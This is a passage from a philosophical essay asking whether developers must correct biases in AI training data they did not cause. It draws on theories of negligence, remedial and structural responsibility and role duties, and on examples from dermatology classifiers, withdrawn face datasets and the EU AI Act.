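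Suppose three teams release identical skin-cancer classifiers that do badly on dark skin. The first team tests its classifier as carefully as anyone could then expect, and releases it before anyone has reported the problem. The second team releases its classifier after the problem has become well known, but never checks for it. This team is negligent because it should have noticed the risk. The third team finds the problem and sells the classifier for use on everyone without a warning. This team is reckless because it knew about the risk. If it had told clinics not to rely on the classifier for dark skin, the risk might have been reasonable.

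The first team has a good excuse only until it hears about the problem. If it then leaves the classifier in use and says nothing, we can blame it even under Saul's view.

Stinson's clearest example of negligence is a 2016 study in which Wu and Zhang trained a classifier to predict "criminality" from photographs of faces. They apparently didn't expect it to do any harm, but much had already been published on why Francis Galton's similar work in the 19th century was bad science and morally objectionable, and on discrimination in whom the police suspect and the courts convict. Stinson is more forgiving of researchers whose standard collections of faces contain few women or Black people, since the causes include who gets to work in computer science and where. That excuse is reasonable for the first people to use those collections, but much weaker for anyone who has used them since 2018, when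 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial systems were far worse at classifying the gender of Black women than of white men.

Some people stay ignorant because they dismiss the evidence. Holroyd cites the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who contrasts people who keep a prejudiced belief despite the evidence against it with someone who has lived in isolation and never seen any. The isolated person has made an honest mistake, and we would expect them to change their mind after meeting people who disprove the belief. Developers who think scans can't be biased could be in either position, and their reaction to the skin-cancer results would be a good sign of which one.

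Knowing that medical AI is often biased gives developers a good reason to check their datasets, even if it doesn't tell them what is wrong with a particular one. One entrepreneur told Aquino and colleagues, "we know about racism, so we expect that we need it to be tested." Checking won't always reveal bias, because some datasets don't record which group each patient belongs to, and the usual tests miss some biases. They missed the bias in the care-management algorithm, so a developer who used costs as a stand-in for need before 2019 might have had a fair excuse. Now that Obermeyer and colleagues have published their findings, a developer who does the same without checking has a much weaker excuse. Nobody can test for every possible bias, but it is reasonable to expect developers to look for those already reported in similar systems and to respond when someone finds a new one.

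## Benefit, ability and unjust social structures

Arguments from harm, negligence and agent-regret all start from something a developer has done. The political philosopher David Miller instead starts from a bad situation and asks who is responsible for putting it right. Miller calls this remedial responsibility, and Butt (2016) explains in *Historical Emissions* that people can have it for situations they did not cause. For example, someone who has promised to pay for any damage a friend does owes the money even though the friend did the damage.

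Miller lists six connections that can give a person remedial responsibility for a situation. Three concern how the situation came about. The person may be to blame for it, may simply have caused it, or may have what Miller calls outcome responsibility, which means the result counts as theirs whether or not anyone would praise or blame them for it. A clumsy gardener, for example, has outcome responsibility for their disappointing flower beds. The other three are benefiting from the situation, being able to put it right, and belonging to the same community as the people who suffer from it.

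If developers did not cause a bias, that rules out only the connections that concern the past. If Miller is right, people who did not cause a harm can still have a duty to correct it, so premise 1 of the argument from non-causation is false.

Thom Brooks, another political philosopher, quotes Miller's reason for looking so widely, which is that it is "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it. But Miller gives no formula for weighing the connections, and thinks we have to rely on our intuitions about each case. In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks objects that this could let wrongdoers escape, because a country that caused another's poverty might not have to relieve it. Similarly, if a hospital's carelessness skewed a dataset and a rich software company could repair it more easily, under Miller's theory the company might have to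 do it. One answer is to have the company act now and recover the cost from the hospital later.

Butt also argues that ignorance does not always cancel a duty to put things right. He is writing about countries that emitted greenhouse gases before anyone understood the danger. He thinks their ignorance doesn't rule out a duty to pay for the damage if we are convinced that they would have done the same had they known, though it may still protect them from blame. Similarly, a team that unknowingly released a biased classifier might owe its patients a remedy if it would have released the classifier even knowing about the bias. The best evidence of this would be how the team treats the problems it does know about. Most of the practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed left fairness out when it competed with a deadline, and a team with that habit would probably have released the classifier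 anyway.

### Gaining from an injustice

Suppose a corrupt official closes a café, and its customers go to the café next door. The second owner did nothing wrong but now earns extra profit only because of the injustice. According to the beneficiary-pays principle, people who gain from an injustice owe something to its victims even if they had no part in it. In earlier work, Butt argued that innocent people can owe compensation when the automatic effects of an injustice benefit them and harm its victims.

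The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* reports a common objection from the debate about climate change, which is that people often can't control whether they benefit. The second owner, for example, could hardly have turned the customers away. But if the owner never has to pay more than the gain, the owner ends up no worse off than if the official had been honest. That reply is less convincing if the owner has already spent the money in good faith.

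Christian Barry and David Wiens defend a narrower principle, that innocent beneficiaries have a special duty to the victims only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. If the official gave the second owner the first owner's coffee machine, the first owner would be without it for as long as the second owner kept it. A neighbour who now enjoys a quieter street has also benefited, but giving up the quiet would not help the first owner.

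Neither version gives the developer of the skin-cancer classifier much of a duty, because the developer gains from the photographs, not from the shortage of dark skin in them. If medicine had always served everyone equally, the collection would have covered more kinds of patient, and the developer could have sold a better classifier to more clinics. The injustice has probably cost the developer money. Leaving the skew uncorrected does save the developer money, but that saving is an improper gain only if the developer already had a duty to correct the skew.

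Lenders are harder to classify. If the effects of discrimination predict who will repay, a lender makes more money by using that information than by ignoring it. But the discrimination itself may have lost the lender business, because without it applicants like Darnell would have earned more and been better customers. Hellman's principle applies whether or not the lender gains.

Developers gain more clearly from cheap labour. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, note that the people who write and label data often have low and unstable pay. If a fairer labour market would have made the labels more expensive, the developer has gained from an injustice. That gives the developer a reason to pay the workers more, but it doesn't explain why the developer owes anything to a patient whose tumour the model missed.

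### Being able to help

The strongest swimmer on a beach seems to have the greatest responsibility to save a drowning child. The blog post *The Capacity to Aid* (2019) uses this example to introduce the principle that remedial responsibility should depend on ability. It also reports Miller's objection that "ability" combines how effective someone's help would be with how great a burden helping would be for them. A hospital's skin clinic might be able to collect photographs of dark-skinned patients fastest, but only by cancelling appointments. A software company might have plenty of money but no patients. It would then be sensible for the company to pay and the clinic to take the photographs.

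The researcher who noticed the skew but never used the photographs might have a duty, and ability is the connection that best explains it. That researcher neither caused the skew nor gained from it, but is one of the few people who know about it and can warn the collection's managers, which would take ten minutes.

If ability were enough to make someone responsible, though, too many people would be, since any rich stranger could also pay for new photographs. Williams, in *Ranking Agents of Justice*, considers when a company should act for justice because the state has failed to, and finds it too simplistic to assign responsibility by ability alone. Doing so would also give a laboratory that has trained its staff to find bias a greater duty than one that neglected to. To avoid rewarding that neglect, we would have to count skills the second laboratory could reasonably have acquired.

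Miller's remaining connection, community, applies only to some developers. A public health service's team building a model for the service's own patients may have ties to those patients that a company selling the same model abroad lacks. Those ties could give the team an additional reason to correct the model, but any duty the company has must rest on something else.

### Injustice without a wrongdoer

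These connections are easiest to apply when we can point to a particular person or organisation. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about injustices to which many people each contribute a little. Himmelreich and Lim retell her story of Sandy in *AI and Structural Injustice*. Sandy is a single mother who has to leave her flat because a property developer has bought the building. She can't afford to live near her job, so she finds a flat 45 minutes away and spends her savings on a car. The new landlord then asks for three months' rent in advance. Sandy doesn't have it, and she and her children may become homeless.

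Everyone who dealt with Sandy may have acted decently and obeyed the law. Young calls her situation a structural injustice, meaning an unjust disadvantage that many people's ordinary actions produce within shared institutions, often with no single wrongdoer.

Himmelreich and Lim use the same idea to explain why American healthcare spends less on Black patients, the disparity that biased the care-management algorithm. Doctors may unknowingly hold widespread assumptions that make them respond less to Black patients' needs. In many parts of the country, white patients live closer to medical services. Black Americans also trust the medical system less on average, which may lead them to seek less care. Each of these could lower spending without anyone deciding to lower it.

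Young's social connection model is an account of who must respond to such injustices. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, contrast it with the usual liability model, on which people are responsible for what they controlled and knew they were doing. The liability model works badly for structural injustice, because no one person's act is enough to produce the result and most people don't know they are contributing. Young kept that model for individual wrongdoing, but proposed that everyone whose actions help maintain an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is mainly about what to do next, and people can fulfil it only by acting together, since nobody can change a social structure alone.

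Young's model still involves causation, because it applies to people who take part in the process that produces the injustice. It doesn't require that a person's act be enough to cause the injustice. A researcher who trains a model on a skewed dataset, reports a good score and so encourages others to use the same dataset takes part in this sense. Someone who accepts premise 1 could therefore agree with Young by counting small contributions as causes. Premise 2 would then be doubtful, at least for developers who use a biased dataset and help keep it standard.

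Himmelreich and Lim reject both the view that only the state has to respond to structural injustice and the view that nobody does. They argue that the second view confuses blame with what a person is required to do. If I accidentally spill water on your laptop, you shouldn't blame me, but I may still have to pay for the repair. In that example, though, I caused the damage, just as the lorry driver caused the child's injuries. Himmelreich and Lim go further and suggest looking for changes that people could make to prevent future injustice, even if those people did not contribute to it. The laptop example doesn't support that step, which depends more on something like Miller's idea of ability.

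### Dividing a shared responsibility

Lin and Chen conclude that nearly everyone shares responsibility for AI bias, from chief executives and engineers to members of the public who use the systems. If so, a developer may reasonably ask what to do. Young suggested four considerations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains using the example of clothes made in sweatshops. They are how much power people have to change things, whether they are privileged enough to bear the burden, whether they have an interest in change, and whether they belong to a group that can already act collectively.

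Applied to the skin photographs, the four considerations might look like this:

| Consideration | A large company selling classifiers | A doctoral student using the collection | An association of dark-skinned patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Can pay for new photographs and delay a release | Can report results by skin tone | Can publicise failures |
| Privilege | Profits from sales and can absorb costs | May gain a publication, but has little money | Has little to spare |
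| Interest | Could sell to more clinics | Small | Wants accurate diagnoses |
| Collective ability | Can work through a trade body | Can work through a laboratory or a conference | Already organises its members |

Young gave responsibility to victims, here the patients, because they have the greatest interest in change and know most about what is wrong, so reforms made without them may take the wrong form. This may seem harsh, though she allowed exceptions where resistance would require extraordinary sacrifices.

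*Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) applies the four considerations to the designers of algorithms. For instance, the few people who choose a measure of fairness have power, and should ask whether satisfying it would do anything about the injustice. Kasirzadeh imagines Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company has driven up house prices. Her landlord evicts her, so she applies for a loan, and an algorithm that meets a standard of equal opportunity gives her the maximum amount. She still can't afford to live in the city and will probably end up deeper in debt.

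Mandy's case shows how a developer could satisfy a fairness measure yet leave the person the measure was meant to help no better off. It is a weaker example of what people owe for problems they did not cause, because the company that supplied the algorithm also drove up the prices. Ordinary liability might be enough to make that company pay. A developer with no connection to the housing market would have a much weaker duty to do anything about Mandy's rent.

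### When powerful people could change things

Young's emphasis on blameless participants may understate the responsibility of some powerful ones. The political theorist Maeve McKeown, as summarised by Branford and Kraft, divides structural injustice into three kinds. Pure injustice results from people acting in morally acceptable ways, and nobody has the power to change it. Avoidable injustice is the kind that powerful agents could change but fail to. McKeown's example is homelessness in rich countries, which their governments could end. Deliberate injustice is the kind that powerful agents keep going for their own gain, as multinational companies do when they threaten to leave a country to keep garment workers' wages low. Powerful agents bear moral responsibility for changing avoidable and deliberate injustices.

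Branford and Kraft classify the way researchers test AI models as an avoidable injustice. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, each of which consists of a dataset and a scoring rule. Kraft and two colleagues had earlier examined 20 question-and-answer benchmarks and found that several had a disproportionate number of questions about men or Western places. Competing for high scores on such benchmarks steers developers much as a test with mostly white faces does.

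This competition resembles a pure structural injustice in that no one person created it and researchers who refuse to take part may harm their careers. But Branford and Kraft argue that its harms can now be foreseen and that the most popular benchmarks increasingly come from well-funded laboratories, which could act differently.

They acknowledge that benchmarks vary too much to classify easily as a whole. Their evidence that rich laboratories have more influence is also stronger than their evidence that those laboratories could change the system. A laboratory can publish a more balanced benchmark, but it matters only if other people use it. The laboratories' power over their own tests is much clearer, since a company that makes a popular benchmark can correct its questions without anyone else's agreement.

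McKeown's distinction also suggests that responsibility for a dataset can change over time. A skewed collection of skin photographs may begin as something close to a pure injustice, if nobody has noticed the problem or could do much about it. The injustice becomes avoidable once the problem is well known and large companies or health services could pay for a better collection. If a company then lobbied against a rule requiring tests on dark skin to save money, its part in the injustice would be deliberate. The doctoral student never has the power to replace the collection, so is not to blame for its continued use, but still has the responsibility Young describes to press for something better.

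### Sharing the burden with the public

Developers may accept all this and still think it unfair to make them bear the burden of a society's history. Greg Demirchyan (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness: challenges to building an effective regulatory regime*, defends a version of that complaint using the example of a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

Demirchyan first supposes that fairness means equal predictive value, so that a high rating is equally likely to be right in every group. If the ratings are less reliable for one group, the cause must lie in the data that went into the tool or in how the developer built it. Since developers control the tool's design, development and use, he thinks they should correct the problem if they can. He counts data they did not create as part of that process. On this view, the maker of a classifier that is less reliable on dark skin is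 still responsible even if someone else took the photographs.

Demirchyan reaches a different conclusion if fairness means equal error rates. Suppose that half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend. Suppose also that, in both groups, 80 per cent of the tool's high ratings are right and the tool catches 80 per cent of the people who will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
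| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk and will reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Rated high risk but won't reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Wrongly rated, out of all who won't reoffend | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

People in group A who won't reoffend are four times as likely as their counterparts in B to get a high rating. The reason is arithmetic. If *p* is the share of a group that will reoffend, *v* the share of high ratings that are right and *s* the share of reoffenders the tool catches, then:

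share wrongly rated high = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

Both *v* and *s* are 0.8 in each group, so the last two terms multiply to 0.2. The first term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which gives 20 and 5 per cent. The gap comes from the difference in reoffending, so a developer can't remove it while keeping *v* and *s* the same in both groups, unless the tool's high ratings are always right.

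Demirchyan thinks this gap strikes us as unjust because the difference in reoffending results from racial injustice. Developers don't control that difference, so making them solely responsible for it seems one-sided. People have a duty not to discriminate, but he denies that they must undo past injustice every time they have an opportunity. He recommends something like progressive taxation, in which many people share the burden. He argues that this would also be more effective, because the public can address the causes of the disparity and a developer can't. Developers would still have some obligations, and the law could assign them specific ones because of their direct role.

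The boundary of the design process is less clear than this suggests. Tools like COMPAS use skewed arrest records as a proxy for reoffending, a problem that Demirchyan also discusses. Some of the apparent difference between the groups may therefore come from the developer's choice of what to predict, which is part of the design process.

The comparison with taxation also leaves open who should do the work. Taxpayers might fund the removal of lead pipes from old houses, but plumbers still have to remove them. A plumber who is only fitting a new tap should still tell the owner about any lead. Similarly, the public could pay for better data and fairer policing while developers choose a better target and explain which errors their tool makes. Demirchyan's argument gives developers a good reason to ask for help with the cost, but a much weaker reason to release the tool without changing or explaining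 anything.

### When contributing to an injustice isn't wrong

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a philosophical paper from Oxford's research archive, challenges the assumption that adding to a structural injustice is always wrong. It gives the example of Taylor Swift, who benefits from prejudices about race, sexuality and appearance. Her sales make her richer and so increase unjust inequalities. Perhaps the state should tax her more, but it seems absurd to say that she may not sell tickets. Parents who move their children from an underfunded state school to a private one may likewise make the state school's problems worse without doing anything wrong.

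The paper applies this to an algorithm that detects an eye disease caused by diabetes. Among people who attend screening, unaided clinicians catch 90 per cent of cases. The algorithm catches 97 per cent in an ethnic minority, M, and even more in everyone else. But members of M often can't afford to take time off work for screening, partly because of discrimination in employment. M makes up at least 20 per cent of people with diabetes but receives only 7.3 per cent of referrals to specialists. With the algorithm, M's share falls to 7.1 per cent because other patients benefit more.

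The algorithm increases an unjust disparity while helping both groups. The paper argues that reasonable people can disagree about whether using it is even pro tanto wrong, since diagnostic tools are not meant to remedy workplace discrimination. It also argues that lawmakers, guideline writers and campaigners must not demand something of people who could reasonably disagree, because this would push them around instead of treating them as equals.

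It therefore proposes that, in such settings, people should call an algorithm biased against a group only if three conditions hold. The algorithm must be less accurate for that group, and using it must lead to a distribution that is unjust by even the most permissive reasonable standard. It must also be beyond reasonable dispute that the injustice arose because the algorithm's users neglected their responsibilities.

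The examples do show that contributing to an injustice isn't always wrong. Young would agree. On her account, a structural injustice can exist without anyone having done wrong, and people who share responsibility for it need not stop everything that contributes to it. Swift could campaign for fairer treatment of other musicians while still selling tickets. The developer of the eye algorithm could release it and tell the health service that members of M are missing their appointments.

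The argument about public demands also doesn't show that developers have no duty, because the paper allows that some moral truths are not publicly justifiable. A developer might therefore have a duty to improve the algorithm for M even if a regulator would be wrong to demand it. The third condition also depends on what people's responsibilities are, so it can't settle whether correcting bias is one of them.

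The paper does not support the argument from non-causation either. If the algorithm caught only 89 per cent of cases in M, fewer than unaided clinicians do, then according to the paper, using it on those patients would be at least pro tanto wrong on any reasonable view. This holds no matter who compiled the images. This minimum standard is low, however. Suppose the developer could raise the figure for M from 97 to 99 per cent by adjusting the algorithm for an afternoon. Some reasonable theories of justice might not require it, but 20 fewer missed cases in every 1,000 would be a strong reason to do it.

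### When others don't do their share

A shared responsibility is easy to neglect because each person can wait for the others. Suppose ten companies sell classifiers trained on the same skewed dataset, and balancing it would take 5,000 new photographs at $100 each. The total cost is $500,000, or $50,000 per company if they split it equally. But an equal split may not be fair. Himmelreich and Lim point out that those who contributed more to an injustice, or have more power to correct it, may have to do more. If the companies paid in proportion to sales, one with half the market would owe $250,000.

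Now suppose the ten companies agree on equal shares and six of them refuse to pay. If the other four pay $50,000 each, they can buy 2,000 photographs. To buy all 5,000, they would have to pay $125,000 each. The philosopher Liam Murphy argues that people need not do more than they would have to if everyone did their part, so the four companies would owe only $50,000 each. It does seem unfair for their bill to rise by 150 per cent because other companies are selfish.

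Murphy's limit leaves the people who need help to suffer for someone else's selfishness. Suppose two adults find two children drowning in a shallow pond, and one adult walks away. The other has saved one child and could easily save the second. Hardly anyone would accept "I have done my share" as a reason to stop. The limit is more plausible when doing more would be a heavy burden, so it may excuse a small company from paying $125,000 without excusing one that could easily afford it. How much a duty to help can demand is a separate question.

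What the four companies should do also depends on what 2,000 photographs would achieve. If the classifiers improve steadily as the collection grows, each company's share does some good whatever the others do. If clinics can't rely on the classifiers for dark skin until the collection has all 5,000, the companies might do more good by spending the money on testing their products and warning clinics.

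The six companies that refused could also use the improved collection without paying for it, so it is rational for each company to hold back even if all ten would prefer to have the photographs. A compulsory levy would solve this problem. A company that supports the levy can fairly complain about having to act alone, but one that lobbies against it can't use the others' failure to pay as an excuse.

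None of this affects what a company should do about its own classifier. The company itself is responsible for checking how well the product works on dark skin and telling clinics the result, because this is not part of a common task that somebody else could do instead. If the other companies leave the collection as skewed as it was, clinics need that warning even more.

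## Duties that come with a role

A company that sells a classifier has to test it because it is the seller, whoever skewed the data. Philosophers call this kind of duty a role obligation, because it comes from the position someone holds. A doctor on a ward must treat illnesses they did not cause, and an engineer who approves a bridge must make sure it can carry traffic they do not control. A passer-by with the same knowledge has a much weaker duty, or none.

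A role can give one person a duty that others with the same abilities don't have. Hundreds of doctors could treat a patient on a hospital ward, but the doctor on duty has to. The duty is also limited, since the ward doctor need not treat everyone in the city. If developers have a similar duty, they owe it to the people their model will be used on, and they need not correct every skewed dataset they hear about.

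### What makes a role binding

A job description can't create a moral duty by itself. A gang's debt collector has clear instructions but no moral duty to follow them. Something else must make a doctor's role binding, perhaps consent, since the doctor agreed to look after patients and could have chosen other work.

Consent does not fully explain the duties that come with a role. The engineer's contract is with an employer, not with the people who will drive over the bridge. A duty based on consent also extends only as far as what the person agreed to, and few developers have promised to serve all groups equally. So even if a defender of the argument from non-causation amends premise 1 to allow for duties that people have accepted, the argument still implies that most developers have no duty to correct dataset bias they did not cause.

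Public reliance can create a duty without any promise. Suppose a man sits in the lifeguard's chair, wearing a lifeguard's shirt, because he likes the view. Parents see him and stop watching their children. He hasn't agreed to guard anyone, but he ought to get down or start watching the water. A company that advertises a tool for reading skin lesions is in a similar position if clinics stop sending doubtful cases to a specialist. The reliance has to be reasonable, however, so a student who posts a model with the warning "not for clinical use" does not take on a duty in this way.

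People who control a risk that others can't inspect may have a duty to manage it, even when nobody relies on them. The operator of a chemical plant must check the valves even if some of the neighbours have never heard of the plant. Patients who don't know that software reads their scans are in a similar position, since they can't examine the model or decide whether to trust it.

Doctors and many engineers need a licence, which a professional body can take away, but anyone may train a model. Developers' duties are therefore harder to enforce and more open to dispute. But the man in the chair had a duty without having a licence. Reliance and control can give people duties to deal with dangers they neither caused nor agreed to take on, so the amended premise fails too.

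These duties are narrower than a duty to repair the data. The plant's operator must make the valves safe or shut the plant, but doesn't have to move the town. A company must find out which patients its classifier works for, and then improve, restrict or withhold it. It has to pay for new photographs only if nothing cheaper would protect the patients as well.

### Four roles and one set of photographs

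A skewed collection of skin photographs may pass through several organisations before it affects a patient, and each has different information and different powers.

| Role | What it can know | What it can change | What happens if it leaves the matter to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset maker, such as a hospital | Where, how and from whom it got the photographs | Who is included, and which labels, warnings and licence go with the data | Later users may have to guess patients' skin tone |
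| Academic researcher | What the documentation reports, and the results for each group if labels exist | The dataset, method, tests and claims in the paper | Others copy the method or model because of its good score |
| Company that releases a model | How the model performs on patients it recruits for testing | The target, the cutoff, the stated use and whether to release | Clinics get a product they can't fully examine |
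| Organisation that uses it, such as a clinic | Who its patients are and what later happens to them | Whether to use the model, on whom and with what checks | The patient bears the error |

The dataset maker can count patients and describe how it found them, but can't foresee every use of the pictures. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposed a standard set of questions for makers to answer about their data, acknowledges this limit. It adds that finding unwanted bias often requires demographic labels, which makers may lack because of privacy rules. A maker without those labels can still disclose that.

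Researchers and companies can often choose among datasets, and accepting the usual one is also a choice. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) notes that taking "no position" on a dataset's ethical questions is still taking a position. A company can also recruit patients of every skin tone and test the finished product on them, which few researchers can afford to do.

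Although the clinic usually knows least about how the model works, it knows most about the model's results. If dark-skinned patients keep returning with tumours that the classifier missed, the clinic will see them first, and the company may never find out unless the clinic reports it. So the clinic and the company each have a duty to inform the other, and a company that gives clinics no way to report errors has caused its own ignorance of them.

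Leaving checks to the next role can greatly increase the risk that a serious bias goes undetected. Suppose each of the four roles would catch 70 per cent of serious biases if it checked, and their checks were independent. If all four checked, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.81 per cent, of those biases would get through. If the first three left the job to the clinic, 30 per cent would. Real checks aren't independent, because missing skin-tone labels make bias harder for everyone to detect, so the gain from repeated checking would be smaller.

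Four checks may also seem wasteful, since people often divide work safely. A surgeon can leave counting swabs to a nurse because both know that it is the nurse's job and that the nurse can do it. A dataset maker who only hopes that a later user will look for skew has no such arrangement with that user.

### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied what happened after two dataset makers tried to withdraw their data. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M held about 10 million images of "celebrities", though many were fairly ordinary people. DukeMTMC came from video of people on Duke University's campus. Critics objected that the people in the images had not consented and that companies tied to mass surveillance were using the data. The makers took both datasets down in April 2019.

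The researchers also examined a third collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), and sampled 946 papers that cited one of the three collections or a derivative. In a one-fifth sample of the relevant papers, they counted 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives in 2020, and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives. This suggests hundreds of uses in the year after the withdrawals, though some of those projects may have begun before then.

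Copies and derivatives kept the data in circulation. Peng and colleagues traced 35 derivative datasets, in which people had cropped, cleaned, relabelled or otherwise reused the images. Fifteen came from the two withdrawn collections, and seven of those were still available with original images. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, separately counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC or datasets made from it, and found that at least 116 used the derived datasets.

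The makers had not clearly told people to stop using the datasets. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed its collection "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised, but the explanation did not appear in official channels. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* notes that makers had withdrawn prominent datasets without any way to notify the people who had downloaded them.

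Licences were not much more effective. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research. Peng and colleagues found 21 public repositories offering models trained on it, but only three kept that restriction, while the other 18 had licences permitting commercial use. The team calls its evidence about actual commercial use tentative, since it came partly from online discussions.

These withdrawals were about consent and surveillance, and the study did not measure harm. The study matters for dataset bias because it shows how easily a warning can fail to reach a dataset's users. If a hospital finds that its collection contains few dark-skinned patients and adds a note to its web page, people who use a copy may never see it. To disclose the skew effectively, the hospital would have to put the warning in the files, require derivatives to carry it and keep a list of users to contact.

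A maker's knowledge can also change. When LFW appeared in 2007, its creators emphasised its diversity, because earlier collections mostly held laboratory pictures. In 2019 its website gained a disclaimer saying that many groups were poorly represented and that nobody should use the dataset to show that a commercial system works. By then, at least four commercial systems were advertising their scores on it. The creators could hardly have warned against that use in 2007, when such systems performed badly, but they could later.

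Peng and colleagues recommend "separating blame from responsibility" and dividing the work. Dataset makers should keep their documentation available and watch how people use the data. Users should study the documentation and consider whether biases might pass into their models. Committees that select conference papers should require authors to justify their choice of dataset and check whether its makers have withdrawn it.

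In interviews, dataset makers worried that their work already earns little credit and that further duties would put people off. This is a serious drawback, because a hospital that had to look after its photographs for 20 years might never publish them, and patients with dark skin would then gain nothing. Princeton CITP suggests that a shared repository could take over much of the work, but somebody would have to pay for it.

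### Do research models carry lighter duties?

LeCun thought that engineers should take more care than researchers, and there are good reasons for this difference. A research model usually affects fewer people, its makers have less money, and its readers are often specialists who can examine it. But these reasons depend on how people use the model, so they may not apply even to a model built entirely by university researchers.

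Two datasets on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing data, show how quickly research can reach patients. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that the statisticians Alexander Gibson and Adrian Barnett identified 124 papers with models built on these datasets. Nobody could establish where the patient records came from. The files held thousands of duplicates and very few missing values, which is unlikely in real medical records.

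Most of the papers nevertheless made practical recommendations for using the models on patients. One reported that its model would be used at a hospital in Indonesia, and another reported that its researchers were deploying their model in a local heart clinic. At least two models had public websites. Gibson and Barnett also found the papers in 86 review articles, where readers would have been even less likely to ask about the original data.

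The excuses, which resemble the ones developers give for bias, shifted responsibility to others. When Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns about one paper, an author replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. Kaggle said that it relies on users to report where data come from, and that such datasets are meant for benchmarking and development, not as primary evidence for medical decisions. The journal later retracted the paper because its authors couldn't vouch for the data.

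The problem in this case was that the records' origin was unknown, not that they were skewed, but anyone who doesn't know where records came from can't know which patients they leave out. The article reports what authors said about clinical use, which isn't proof that patients were treated on that basis.

Reuse of finished models is also common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where people share them. They traced large families of models in which developers had fine-tuned one model (trained it further for a new purpose) to make another, and often fine-tuned the new one as well. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7 per cent of model downloads from the site went to models at least two such steps from the original.

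The two studies show that publishing a model can lead to a long series of models that other people build from it. Neither study measured how bias passes from a model to those built from it, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the model on real people. The researchers who built the original can't test every later model, but they are often the only ones who know what was in the first dataset.

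The uses a team can reasonably foresee are therefore a better guide to its duties than whether it calls its model research. A doctoral student who describes a method and releases no trained model may only need to report the skew and avoid broad claims. If the student posts the trained model under a licence that allows commercial use, the student should include a warning about the skew with the model, along with results for each skin tone if the student can get them. A professor who recommends the model for patients invites others to rely on it and should test it about as carefully as a company would. A company whose product sorts holiday photographs may have weaker duties than that professor.

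### What the professional codes ask

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, adopted its current code of ethics in 2018. One principle in the code is to "be fair and take action not to discriminate", and the explanation covers technology that worsens existing inequities as well as technology that creates new ones. The code also calls for "extraordinary care" in identifying and mitigating the risks of machine-learning systems. Under the code, if a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, professionals should reassess it often or not deploy it.

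Under the ACM code, those responsible for unintended harm are "obliged to undo or mitigate the harm as much as possible". Lack of intent is therefore no excuse for bias, but the code doesn't settle whether this duty applies to developers who used other people's data, because it leaves open who is responsible.

The code of ethics of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, is more specific about data. Under the code, authors should assess how well their datasets represent the intended population and tell readers what they find. They should also check data and models for bias based on protected characteristics, such as race or gender, document what they release, and stop using datasets that their makers have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them.

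These requests apply no matter who caused the bias. Most are for authors to investigate and disclose, and none requires a researcher who finds a skewed collection to balance it. These limits fit what a researcher can usually know and change.

ACM members and NeurIPS authors have agreed to these codes, so they have some duty to follow them. For developers who haven't agreed to them, the codes are evidence of what many people in the field consider reasonable, and they make it harder to claim that checking for bias is someone else's job. But a profession can be wrong about its own duties, and its members have an interest in not making those duties too demanding.

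### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains a legal duty close to the one in dispute. The European Commission's *Article 10* (2026), the official page on the rule, summarises it as requiring high-risk AI systems to use data that are relevant, representative and free of errors. The text itself requires only that the data be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. High-risk systems include those for certain listed purposes, such as judging people's creditworthiness, and some that form part of products covered by EU safety law.

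Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their datasets for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases they find. A provider is anyone who develops a system or has it developed, and then puts it on the market or into service. A provider who bought photographs from a hospital has the same duty as one who took them.

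Providers don't have to comply with this yet. The Act generally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadlines. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, these rules will apply to the listed purposes from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

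The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also describes the detection and correction of bias as "a substantial public interest". The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The amendment extends that permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, because bias can arise there too. This only partly solves the problem of missing labels, because it lets a company check its results by ethnicity but doesn't require a hospital to have recorded patients' ethnicity.

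Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act does not apply to systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". If a company later builds a credit-scoring product on a university's model, the product isn't exempt, and the company has to examine data it may never have seen. A researcher who documented the data would make that examination possible, although Article 10 doesn't require documentation from someone whose only purpose was research.

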